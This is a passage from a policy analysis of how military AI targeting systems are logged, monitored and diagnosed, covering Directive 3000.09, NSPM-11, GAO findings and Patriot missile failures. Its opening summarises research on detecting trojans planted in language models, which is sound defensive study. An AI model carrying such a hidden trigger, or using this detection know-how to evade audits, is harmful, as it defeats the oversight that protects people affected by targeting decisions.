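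False alarms matter because deliberate poisoning is probably rare. If one model in 100 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90 percent of poisoned models but also flags 10 percent of clean ones, only about 8 percent of the models it flags will be poisoned.

Results for language models were uneven. In one late round, four teams' best detectors scored perfectly on models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance in the worst case was roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round, on a question-answering task, less reliable triggers had barely reduced the scores. An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an enemy who can show it to a system many times.

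Examining the models' internals also had mixed success. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal values, could detect when a trojan was active. Their average AUC was 0.998 when the model had been trained to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. Evaluators trained these probes on labeled examples, so they already knew what to look for. Sparse autoencoders trained on two question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned, did not isolate a feature for the trigger.

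The problem of removing a trojan is still unsolved. Repairs can weaken one, but defenders can't be certain that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues also list models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the program's gaps. These categories include much of what a military might use for planning and targeting.

### A small classifier on a drone

The drone's classifier writes no reasoning trace and sends no messages to other systems, so investigators can study only its inputs, outputs and parameters. Its small size helps, because weight analysis works best on smaller models and a developer could feasibly train many copies of a small classifier, some with planted triggers, as a reference set.

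Investigators may not even need the parameters. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), general-purpose language models audited small networks that predict clinical risk. One task was to find groups of patients whose predicted risk differed from what their other characteristics implied. The auditors had the parameters alone, the parameters and a calculator, or a calculator and the network's predictions but no parameters. Being able to compute mattered more than having the parameters. These networks are much simpler than image classifiers, but the same kind of audit could search for vehicles that score higher for "launcher" than their shape and load justify.

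A classifier has no aim beyond matching a pattern, so an experiment that shows it responds to earthworks also shows what it pursues. A targeting agent's action can serve several aims, so investigators would need the kinds of evidence that Wijk and colleagues had, along with a working copy of the model, which Wijk's team lacked.

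## What do Directive 3000.09 and the rules around it require?

Investigators can rerun a decision or audit a model only if somebody kept the inputs, the log and the exact version of the model. Directive 3000.09 is the main rule on whether anyone has to keep them for American weapons. The January 2023 text covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

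### Records, explanations and monitoring

Four paragraphs of the Department of Defense text bear most directly on diagnosis.

| Paragraph | Duty | Who carries it out | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | Use technologies and data sources that people can audit and explain | Designers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
| 3.c | Collect data after initial operational testing, and test later changes | Weapons programs, as the test director directs | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
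| 3.d | Monitor for changes in design or environment that call for new tests | The part of the department that owns the weapon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
| 4.1.d | Have a monitoring regime in place before fielding | Three senior officials verify it | Only autonomous weapons that need senior review |

Paragraph 1.2.a calls for technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This wording requires that people be able to explain the technology, even if the weapon produces no explanations itself. The directive does not define "relevant personnel", who could be developers, operators or outside auditors. It also qualifies the requirement with the word "appropriate" and ties it to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

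An engineer might satisfy this requirement by describing the design of the drone's classifier and showing an auditor where its training pictures came from, without knowing why the classifier labeled irrigation pipes as a launcher. On a stricter reading, a technology is auditable only if it leaves records of individual decisions. The wording supports either reading. Requiring an explanation for every output would create a different problem, because a program could comply by attaching saliency maps that look sensible but don't depend on what the model learned.

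Paragraph 3.c applies after initial operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a weapon under realistic conditions. It requires programs to collect system data "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees such testing. Under paragraph 2.5.c, the director also sets standards for data collection and monitoring after fielding. The amount of evidence that survives therefore depends on what one office orders.

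The same paragraph requires tests after any change to the weapon, to check that critical safety features still work. It describes part of this testing in terms of operating states. Suppose an armed version of the drone has four states: search, track, attack and return. A table of 16 entries, which the directive calls a state transition matrix, records which state can follow which. If engineers add a fifth state, the matrix changes, and the test director may order new tests of the whole system. If they retrain the classifier instead, the drone will switch from search to track for different vehicles, but all 16 entries stay the same. The retrained drone still needs "appropriate" tests, but the directive mentions a possible retest of the whole system only for changes to the matrix. This scheme suits software with written rules better than a neural network, whose behavior can change completely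 without any change to its states.

The one stated purpose of monitoring under paragraph 3.d is to find out when changes in the design or the environment make further tests necessary. A classifier that has always mistaken earthworks for launchers has not changed, so its ordinary use would not call for a new test. Moving the drone to a region where farmers build earth banks would call for new tests, which could reveal the fault if they included trucks parked beside the banks.

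Paragraph 4.1.d is more specific. Under it, the monitoring regime must catch and deal with changes in the weapon's surroundings, in the data it receives and in how people use it, if those changes could help cause a failure. The list does not include outcomes. A program could therefore comply by using a drift detector that compares live pictures with reference pictures, although such detectors miss any error already present in the reference period.

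Other passages imply that somebody looks at results. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in use. However, the directive does not require anyone to check a sample of engagements for such problems.

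Reviewers verify the monitoring regime before fielding, but it is not on the list of checks before formal development. A recorder adds weight and uses power and radio bandwidth, which designers allocate early. A weapon with no room for a recorder could therefore pass the first review, and adding one at the second would be expensive.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not specify a log format, a retention period or an alarm threshold, and it does not explicitly require anyone to find the cause of repeated errors. Each of these omissions would have affected the inquiry into the pipe truck.

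Without a required log format, the drone's maker could record the label "launcher" but not the runner-up label or what the officer's screen displayed. If no retention period applied, the recorder could overwrite its data before the patrol found the pipes. Without an alarm threshold, one unit could investigate when its error rate reached 8 percent, while another could wait until it reached 30 percent.

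The most serious of these gaps is that nobody has to find out why a system failed. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. A unit could withdraw the classifier, have it retrained and return it to service without anyone learning why it had failed. The new version could then have the same fault.

Some of this detail may belong in other documents, since Pentagon directives set policy, and manuals and standards usually supply the technical requirements. Directive 3000.09 refers designers to Military Standard 882E, a general safety standard under which programs keep tracking hazards after fielding. In December 2024 the department also issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. An engineer who follows the safety standard well will probably look for the cause of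 a repeated error. But the standard was written for hazards of every kind, and a team can treat an error as a known hazard and reduce its effects without asking what objective a network learned.

The Pentagon has specific record-keeping rules for AI tools that help people write code. An instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software", and include the record in a package of evidence that accompanies the software. An investigator could use this record to learn which coding assistant worked on a targeting program, but Directive 3000.09 has no equally explicit requirement to record which version of a classifier labeled a particular truck.

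### Who has to pass senior review

The Department of Defense normally requires approval from three top officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before it is fielded. Formal development begins after engineers have completed and reviewed a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

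The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same conditions of supervision and target;
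- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The duties in Section 3, including monitoring under paragraph 3.d, still apply to exempt weapons, but senior officials do not have to verify a monitoring regime for them.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapon systems. In the pipe truck case, the same classifier could make the same mistake in four settings, but because of these boundaries the duties range from none to both monitoring and senior review.

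| Where the classifier runs | Status | Monitoring under 3.d | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unarmed surveillance drone, with another unit carrying out the strike | Outside the directive as an unarmed platform | Not required | Not required |
| An armed drone that attacks only vehicles an officer selects | Semi-autonomous | Required | Not required |
| A supervised gun that defends a base against incoming drones | Autonomous but exempt | Required | Not required |
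| An armed drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself | Autonomous | Required | Required, unless waived |

The drone in the original example belongs in the top row because it only filmed the road, and an officer decided to attack. Directive 3000.09 did not require anyone to monitor the drone unless it counts as part of a larger weapon system.

The exemption for local defense exists because missiles and drones can arrive too fast for a person to approve every shot. But speed also raises the risk of misidentification. The crew of the Vincennes mistakenly believed they were defending their ship against an attacking F-14. A supervised autonomous system in the same role today would probably be exempt from senior review.

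The remaining safety and legal reviews matter more for these exempt weapons, and the Pentagon is shortening them for defenses against drones. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28, 2026, that bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services should complete legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Approvers will also issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system while others complete the longer-term documentation. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable, but a second safety review now depends on someone noticing a material change, so a poorly monitored system may never get one.

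An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The directive refers to intended missions, environments and targets, so an army that plans to move a weapon from desert to forest needs a new approval. If the desert itself changes, as when pipe trucks fill a road in planting season, the wording points to further testing under paragraph 3.d and not necessarily to a new senior review.

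In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers the senior approvals and the rest of Section 4, so it can remove the requirement to check that a monitoring regime exists. It does not cover the duties in Section 3 to test, collect data and monitor, so a unit would still have to carry them out, without any senior official having confirmed that it could.

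Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense reports that he called the changes from the 2012 version "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said that science and technology research falls outside the policy. An early experiment such as the Air Force's missile finder would probably not have needed approval. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes how the Pentagon has kept quiet about the reviews, so the public can't easily judge how strict they are.

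### Whether decision-support software counts

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes Maven in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* as software that finds and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The wording of Directive 3000.09 does not make clear whether the directive applies to such software.

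The Department of Defense directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank those already selected. Maven's work closely matches these functions. Whether the directive covers such software therefore depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system. The directive takes that term from the department's dictionary, which has long used it for weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to operate them. A program that sends targets to a single missile battery looks like part of the battery, while one that serves a whole headquarters and sends targets to aircraft, ships and artillery looks more like a separate information system.

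CSIS would treat the whole "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right, including the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also finds disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means but favors updating the existing definitions.

The revised joint targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported in June 2026 makes the ambiguity more urgent, because it foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor. Human monitoring alone does not take a weapon out of the autonomous category, since the directive's definition expressly includes weapons that can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override them. A targeting program that would start an attack unless an officer stopped it would therefore be autonomous in function,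 and the only remaining question would be whether it counts as a "weapon system".

Under the directive, a system is at most semi-autonomous if a person approves each target, and the Pentagon insists that people will stay involved in critical decisions. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without setting a minimum time or amount of evidence for an approval. One of Abraham's sources said he spent 20 seconds on each target with Lavender, and an officer who did the same could argue that he still made the selection.

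The burden of bringing decision-support software under the directive depends on how the software is classified. If it were classified as an autonomous weapon, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to approve every substantial change to its algorithms, which would be hard to reconcile with frequent updates. If it were classified as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not need senior review, but its owners would have to collect data, test changes and monitor it. Adding a few words to the semi-autonomous definition to name targeting software would close most of the gap. That supports Tan's preference for updating the directive, at least for software that cannot start an attack by itself.

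### The 2026 memorandum and the overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders the revision of the directive. The memorandum groups its policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Most of its deadlines are meant to speed up adoption. For example, agencies have 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors.

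The memorandum's heading on assurance is the most relevant to monitoring. The memorandum requires all AI adopted by the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct the system when necessary.

This definition is broader than the monitoring regime in the 2023 directive. It includes outcomes, which the 2023 list leaves out, and it applies to all AI that these agencies adopt, so it would cover the unarmed drone and the targeting software at a headquarters. But it describes only an ability to monitor, so an agency could build a system whose outcomes people can monitor and then never send a patrol to check them.

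The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. It is the closest term in these rules to the opposite of misalignment, and the 2023 directive has no equivalent. Like controllability, it concerns what people can do to a system, not whether they succeeded. The developers of the drone's classifier shaped its internal behavior through training, but it still learned to look for earthworks. A useful rule would also require evidence of which objective the system had learned.

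The White House memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting, analyzing and repairing degraded performance from malfunctions or attacks. This is close to the missing duty to find causes, but a system with a wrong objective may perform the same way from its first day and so never degrade. The memorandum's public text never uses the term in an instruction, though it provides for a classified annex that might.

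Two other documents could add technical detail. The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating national security AI to White House officials and the national cyber director. The White House budget office and a committee that oversees national security computer systems had 90 days to issue a governance policy with reporting requirements. That policy replaces guidance under National Security Memorandum-25, which NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced.

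The update to Directive 3000.09 was due on September 3, 2026, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public one. The memorandum requires the secretary to issue an update and review it every year, but does not require him to publish it.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, and that its planners will confer with Congress about giving it powers to buy equipment, much as a military service does. The 2023 directive, which predates the command, assigns the detailed duties of design, testing and monitoring to the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities.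 Most of the duties it gives other combatant commanders concern how they use weapons. If the new command buys its own drones, the directive's general duty on whichever component owns a weapon would still apply to it, but the detailed duties would apply to its commander only if the directive were revised to include that position.

### What Congress learns

Congress has imposed reporting duties through its annual defense authorization acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including waivers. The fiscal 2026 act also requires notifying the committees of waivers.

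These rules would help a congressional committee learn that the Pentagon had rushed a weapon past senior review. But they cover decisions to approve and field weapons, so a fielded weapon could repeat the same mistake for a year without triggering any of them. A member of Congress who wanted to know the weapon's error rate, or whether its monitor had ever raised an alarm, would have to ask separately.

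### Practice inside the Pentagon

GAO looked at how the department applies its broader policy on responsible AI, which Directive 3000.09 makes binding for AI in weapons. According to GAO, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, one of which encourages real-time monitoring. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come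 from a memorandum, not a binding instruction.

Ten projects are too few to establish a rate for the department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. An official whose project is years from deployment may have a good reason for not knowing whether monitoring will happen. Still, recorders and data links have to be part of the design, so that official may be putting off the decision until the design is hard to change. For an autonomous weapon close to fielding, the same answer would suggest that the project was not ready for its second senior review.

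The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and takes its definition of "robust AI" from it. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council that was supposed to help solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that closer collaboration could have helped with difficulties they faced during that time.

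Staffing is another weakness. The directive assigns the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to monitor and evaluate AI in weapons and advise the secretary. The Responsible AI Division within that office had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest. GAO also reports that the department moved the office down a level in August 2025. The office used to report to the deputy secretary, who decides on waivers under Directive 3000.09, and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who approves weapons for development. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed, according to KJZZ.

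The operational test office has lost people too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut matters for diagnosis because the directive leaves much to the test director, who decides what data programs collect after initial testing, sets standards for monitoring and may order new tests when a weapon changes. The office may keep these powers but lack the people to write the standards or read the data that programs send back. Its manual on testing AI dates from five months before the cut.

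### Flexible duties and measurable ones

There is a good case for leaving numbers out of the directive. It covers both a homing missile that destroys itself after a minute of flight and a ship's defensive gun that has room for years of data. A retention period long enough to be useful on the ship might be impossible for the missile. An alarm threshold that suits a base with a thousand engagements a month would produce mostly false alarms in a unit with ten. Detailed rules also go out of date as technology changes. The current version of the directive took effect two months after the release of ChatGPT, and a log format from that time would probably not have included the tool calls of an AI agent. Programs might also meet a fixed minimum and do no more.

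An auditor can't measure compliance with flexible duties. Suppose one program compares the average brightness of its pictures once a month, and another scores every picture and sends patrols to a random sample of strike sites. An inspector might prefer the second, but both have a monitoring regime, so the inspector would struggle to show that the first had broken a rule, even after a hundred mistaken strikes.

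Requiring each program to set its own numbers before fielding would largely address both concerns. The program would state what it records, how long it keeps the data, how large an increase in errors it expects to detect and who investigates an alarm. The drone's unit, for example, could commit to the 383 random checks needed to detect a rise in errors from 5 to 8 percent. The missile program could commit to storing less data but conducting more test firings. Reviewers would judge whether these commitments were adequate, and auditors could later count the checks. Such a rule would cost money and take up patrols, and it would force some programs to admit that they could detect only very large changes.

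The Pentagon already sets measurable duties when it wants work done quickly. The counter-drone memorandum assigns every approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a process for escalation, and ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. A similar rule for monitoring could require a named person to explain in writing, within a set time, why a weapon had repeated an error.

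The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of its broader rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. JSP 936 applies to AI across the ministry, whether or not it belongs to a weapon, and makes named senior officers responsible for its use. It would cover a British unit using the surveillance drone, even though the drone is unarmed. This scope avoids the American dispute over whether targeting software is a weapon system, but JSP 936 leaves most technical measures to individual projects, so an auditor would still need each project's own numbers.

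The yearly review that NSPM-11 orders weakens the argument that specific rules go out of date too quickly. More than ten years passed between the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09, and any log format would have become outdated in that time. With a review every year, the Pentagon could correct a poor threshold or add a new kind of record within months.

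## What happens to logs and monitors in combat?

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a rounding error in its timekeeping had made its radar search the wrong place. The Army had known about the error for two weeks because Israeli crews had recorded it on their own Patriots.

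### The clock at Dhahran

Patriot follows a missile by predicting where it will appear next and ignoring everything outside a small region around that point, called the range gate. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number, then converted the count for use in its prediction. Its registers held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the stored value was about 0.000000095 too small. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so after $t$ hours the computer's time was off by about

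$$36{,}000\,t\times 0.000000095\approx 0.0034\,t\ \text{seconds}.$$

The gate moved off the target by this error multiplied by the missile's speed, which is about 2,000 meters per second in GAO's figures.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
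| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. On February 11 the office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. Army officials did not do that calculation. They considered the Israeli experience unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

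They still wrote a correction and released it on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. The corrected software had to travel by air and road in wartime and reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A message telling crews to do this every 8 hours would probably have kept the battery working until the software arrived.

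The fault was a systematic deviation, since the same running time and missile speed always produced the same error. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so the fault did not come from a learned objective. If investigators had fed the radar data from the attack into a freshly started copy of the software, the error would not have appeared, because the clock would have started at zero. A log for replay therefore has to include the system's internal state, such as how long it has been running, as well as its inputs and version.

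### Recorders left off

American Patriots could not have supplied the recordings that exposed the error, because the system had no built-in data recorder and US commanders decided against using the portable ones available. They believed that a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. This was a reasonable worry, because a battery can't intercept missiles while it is shut down, but Israeli commanders faced the same missiles and used the recorders. A designer can reduce the risk of a shutdown by building the recorder in, giving it a one-way connection so that it can't send anything back to the weapon, and testing the two together before a war.

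Without recorders, the Army struggled to establish how often Patriot had destroyed a Scud. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the Army's official claims fell from 100 percent during the war to 52 percent by 1992, and it had high confidence in only 25 percent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 percent.

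Some of the surviving records were misleading. Patriot's computer registered a "probable kill" when its missile detonated near the target's calculated position. The Army told the committee that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still register a probable kill. The entry depended on the system's own estimate of the target's position, so it could not reveal an error in that estimate.

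Other records survived only if an operator saved them. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) explains that an operator had to press a button to print the tracking data for an engagement, while Scuds were falling. The Army could show such data for only about 20 percent of the warhead kills it claimed. Crews may have been more likely to press the button when an engagement seemed to go well or when they had a spare moment, so the printouts can't be treated as a random sample.

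The Army filled the gaps with weaker evidence. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, describes a spreadsheet that officials compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. A second document listed a warhead as destroyed unless somebody found damage on the ground, although some units never looked. One engineer examined the impact sites during two visits totaling 24 days, often after others had filled the craters and removed the debris.

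Video did not settle the matter either. Theodore Postol of MIT told the House committee that news footage of about 25 interception attempts showed nearly all the Patriots missing by hundreds of meters. Peter Zimmerman, another physicist, replied that a Scud could travel 35 meters between two video frames, so a successful interception would look like a late detonation. A one-frame delay would make it impossible to confirm a hit at 5 or 10 meters, but would not by itself explain a miss of several hundred. The dispute lasted for years, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed it eight years after the war.

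Army officials told Congress that they had collected the best data they could because "it was a war, not a test range". That is a fair reason for not having high-speed cameras, but it doesn't explain the missing recorders, since the Israelis used recorders in the same war.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On March 22, 2003, a battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On April 2, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A US Army study of how people worked with the system, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, including these two.

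The Tornado inquiry had much better evidence than the 1991 assessments. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British board had the aircraft's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The board identified eight contributory factors. The last column sorts them by kind of cause, which the board did not do.

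| Factor | What the board found | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles | They covered missiles available worldwide, not the known Iraqi threat, and the descending Tornado fitted them | Badly specified rule |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a misidentified friendly aircraft | Badly specified rule |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Human and organizational |
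| Battery operating alone | Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States | Poor communications |
| Battery's identification procedures | It had not loaded one set of codes that all coalition aircraft used | Operator or supply error |
| Tornado's identification equipment | It had a fault unknown to the crew | Equipment fault |
| Aircraft routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions | Planning error |
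| Orders and instructions | Guidance on flying without working identification equipment was misleading | Planning error |

The equipment fault is the least certain of these. The Tornado carried a device that answers coded radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly. Ground crew had tested it before takeoff, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board considered a power failure most likely, partly because some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Investigators had recovered a flight recorder, but they still had to infer the cause from the missing replies.

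US Central Command's summary attributed the misidentification to the failed device and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but also faulted the rules themselves. The two accounts are compatible but imply different fixes. A new power supply would have protected that Tornado, but other aircraft would still have been at risk if their devices failed and their descent fitted the same broad criteria.

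According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery in the F/A-18 case reported the jet as a missile to the center that coordinated air defense. The center served as a second check but made the same mistake, labeling the jet's path a missile track.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes" of these incidents. The panel was more certain about three general weaknesses: poor electronic identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defense systems, and largely automatic operation.

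The two errors make up 18 percent of the 11 engagements (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 52 percent), but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 missions. A monitor that counted only engagements would have had 11 cases in the whole war, but could have had many more if it had also recorded every friendly aircraft that Patriot briefly classified as a missile. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had already revealed such misclassifications. Software upgrades did not fully address them, and the information did not reach operator training. As at Dhahran, people had recorded evidence of the problem but did not act on it in time.

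### How records disappear

Losing the radio link is the most common threat to a drone's log. The drone that filmed the pipe truck streams video at 8 megabits per second. If jamming leaves it 64 kilobits per second, one minute of video takes 125 minutes to send. That link could carry forty 200-byte records a second, each with room for the label, the main scores, the software version and a hash of the frame. A 100-kilobyte compressed picture would take 12.5 seconds. A recorder designed for war should therefore send the short records first, then one picture for each proposed target, and leave the full video for the flight home.

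A drift monitor at headquarters can check only the pictures that reach it, and these come disproportionately from places without jamming. If the monitor raises no alarm, the inputs may be normal or the unusual ones may not have arrived. It should display how many pictures it received from each area, so that an officer doesn't mistake missing data for stable conditions.

The drone can't store everything it records. If it saves video only when its classifier gives the label "launcher", the archive, like the strike records, will contain none of the launchers the classifier mistook for trucks. Saving a random 1 percent of the remaining video would add only about 0.7 gigabytes on a 20-hour flight, and analysts could multiply the number of missed launchers in that sample by 100 to estimate how many the classifier missed in total.

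The pace of combat can leave even complete records unread. The White House counted 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If reviewing one strike took two hours, reviewing them all would take about 86 analysts working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random tenth of the strikes would take nine. Operators also have little time to notice what a log might show. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

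Armies also send systems to war before the supporting equipment is ready. In August 1990 the US Army had only three PAC-2 missiles, the version designed to destroy an incoming warhead. Davis reports that the Army and its main contractor changed Patriot's software in less than a week so it could engage the faster Iraqi version of the Scud. Emergency production supplied about 600 missiles to the Gulf region by the end of January. This speed may have saved lives, but engineers who field a system that quickly have little time to measure its normal error rate or collect the reference data that a drift monitor needs. The urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon skip senior review, could have a similar effect.

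### When failures destroy their own evidence

In war, the conditions that cause an error often destroy its record too, so the surviving logs are likely to underrepresent errors. Jamming that removes half the frames from a classifier's input can also cut the link that carries its log. An anti-aircraft gun may shoot down a drone that fails to recognize it, destroying the recorder on board.

Suppose a unit's drones carry out 1,000 engagements, 100 of them faulty. The unit recovers logs from 70 percent of the sound engagements but only 30 percent of the faulty ones.

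| | Engagements | Logs recovered | Logs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 630 | 270 |
| Faulty | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 340 |

The true error rate is 10 percent, but the rate in the recovered logs is 30 out of 660, or about 4.5 percent. In general, if $e$ is the true rate, $e'$ the apparent one, and $r_f$ and $r_s$ the shares of faulty and sound engagements that return a log, then

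$$\frac{e'}{1-e'}=\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{r_f}{r_s}.$$

Here the true odds of an error are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3/7 gives 1 to 21, or about 4.5 percent. With ten times as many engagements, the estimate would still be about 4.5 percent, but its margin of uncertainty would be narrower and therefore more misleading.

Selection at other stages multiplies the odds by a further factor. If patrols are also half as likely to check an error as a sound strike, the apparent odds of error fall to 1 to 42 and the apparent error rate to 2.3 percent.

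The bias can also change over time. Suppose the enemy improves its jamming, and the share of faulty engagements that return a log drops from 30 to 10 percent. The unit sees the apparent error rate fall to 1.6 percent, although the drones make as many mistakes as before. The change is hard to detect from the share of missing logs, which rises only from 34 to 36 percent.

The first safeguard is to keep a list of launches at the base, so that analysts know how many logs are missing. With 340 missing, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all of those engagements were sound, to 37 percent, if none were. Analysts cannot narrow this range from the 660 recovered logs alone, but the unit can investigate a random sample of the missing cases, perhaps by sending a second drone to film each site. If it investigates 50 and finds 10 faulty, the estimated error rate for all 1,000 engagements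 is about 10 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 15 percent.

### Updates and the statistical count

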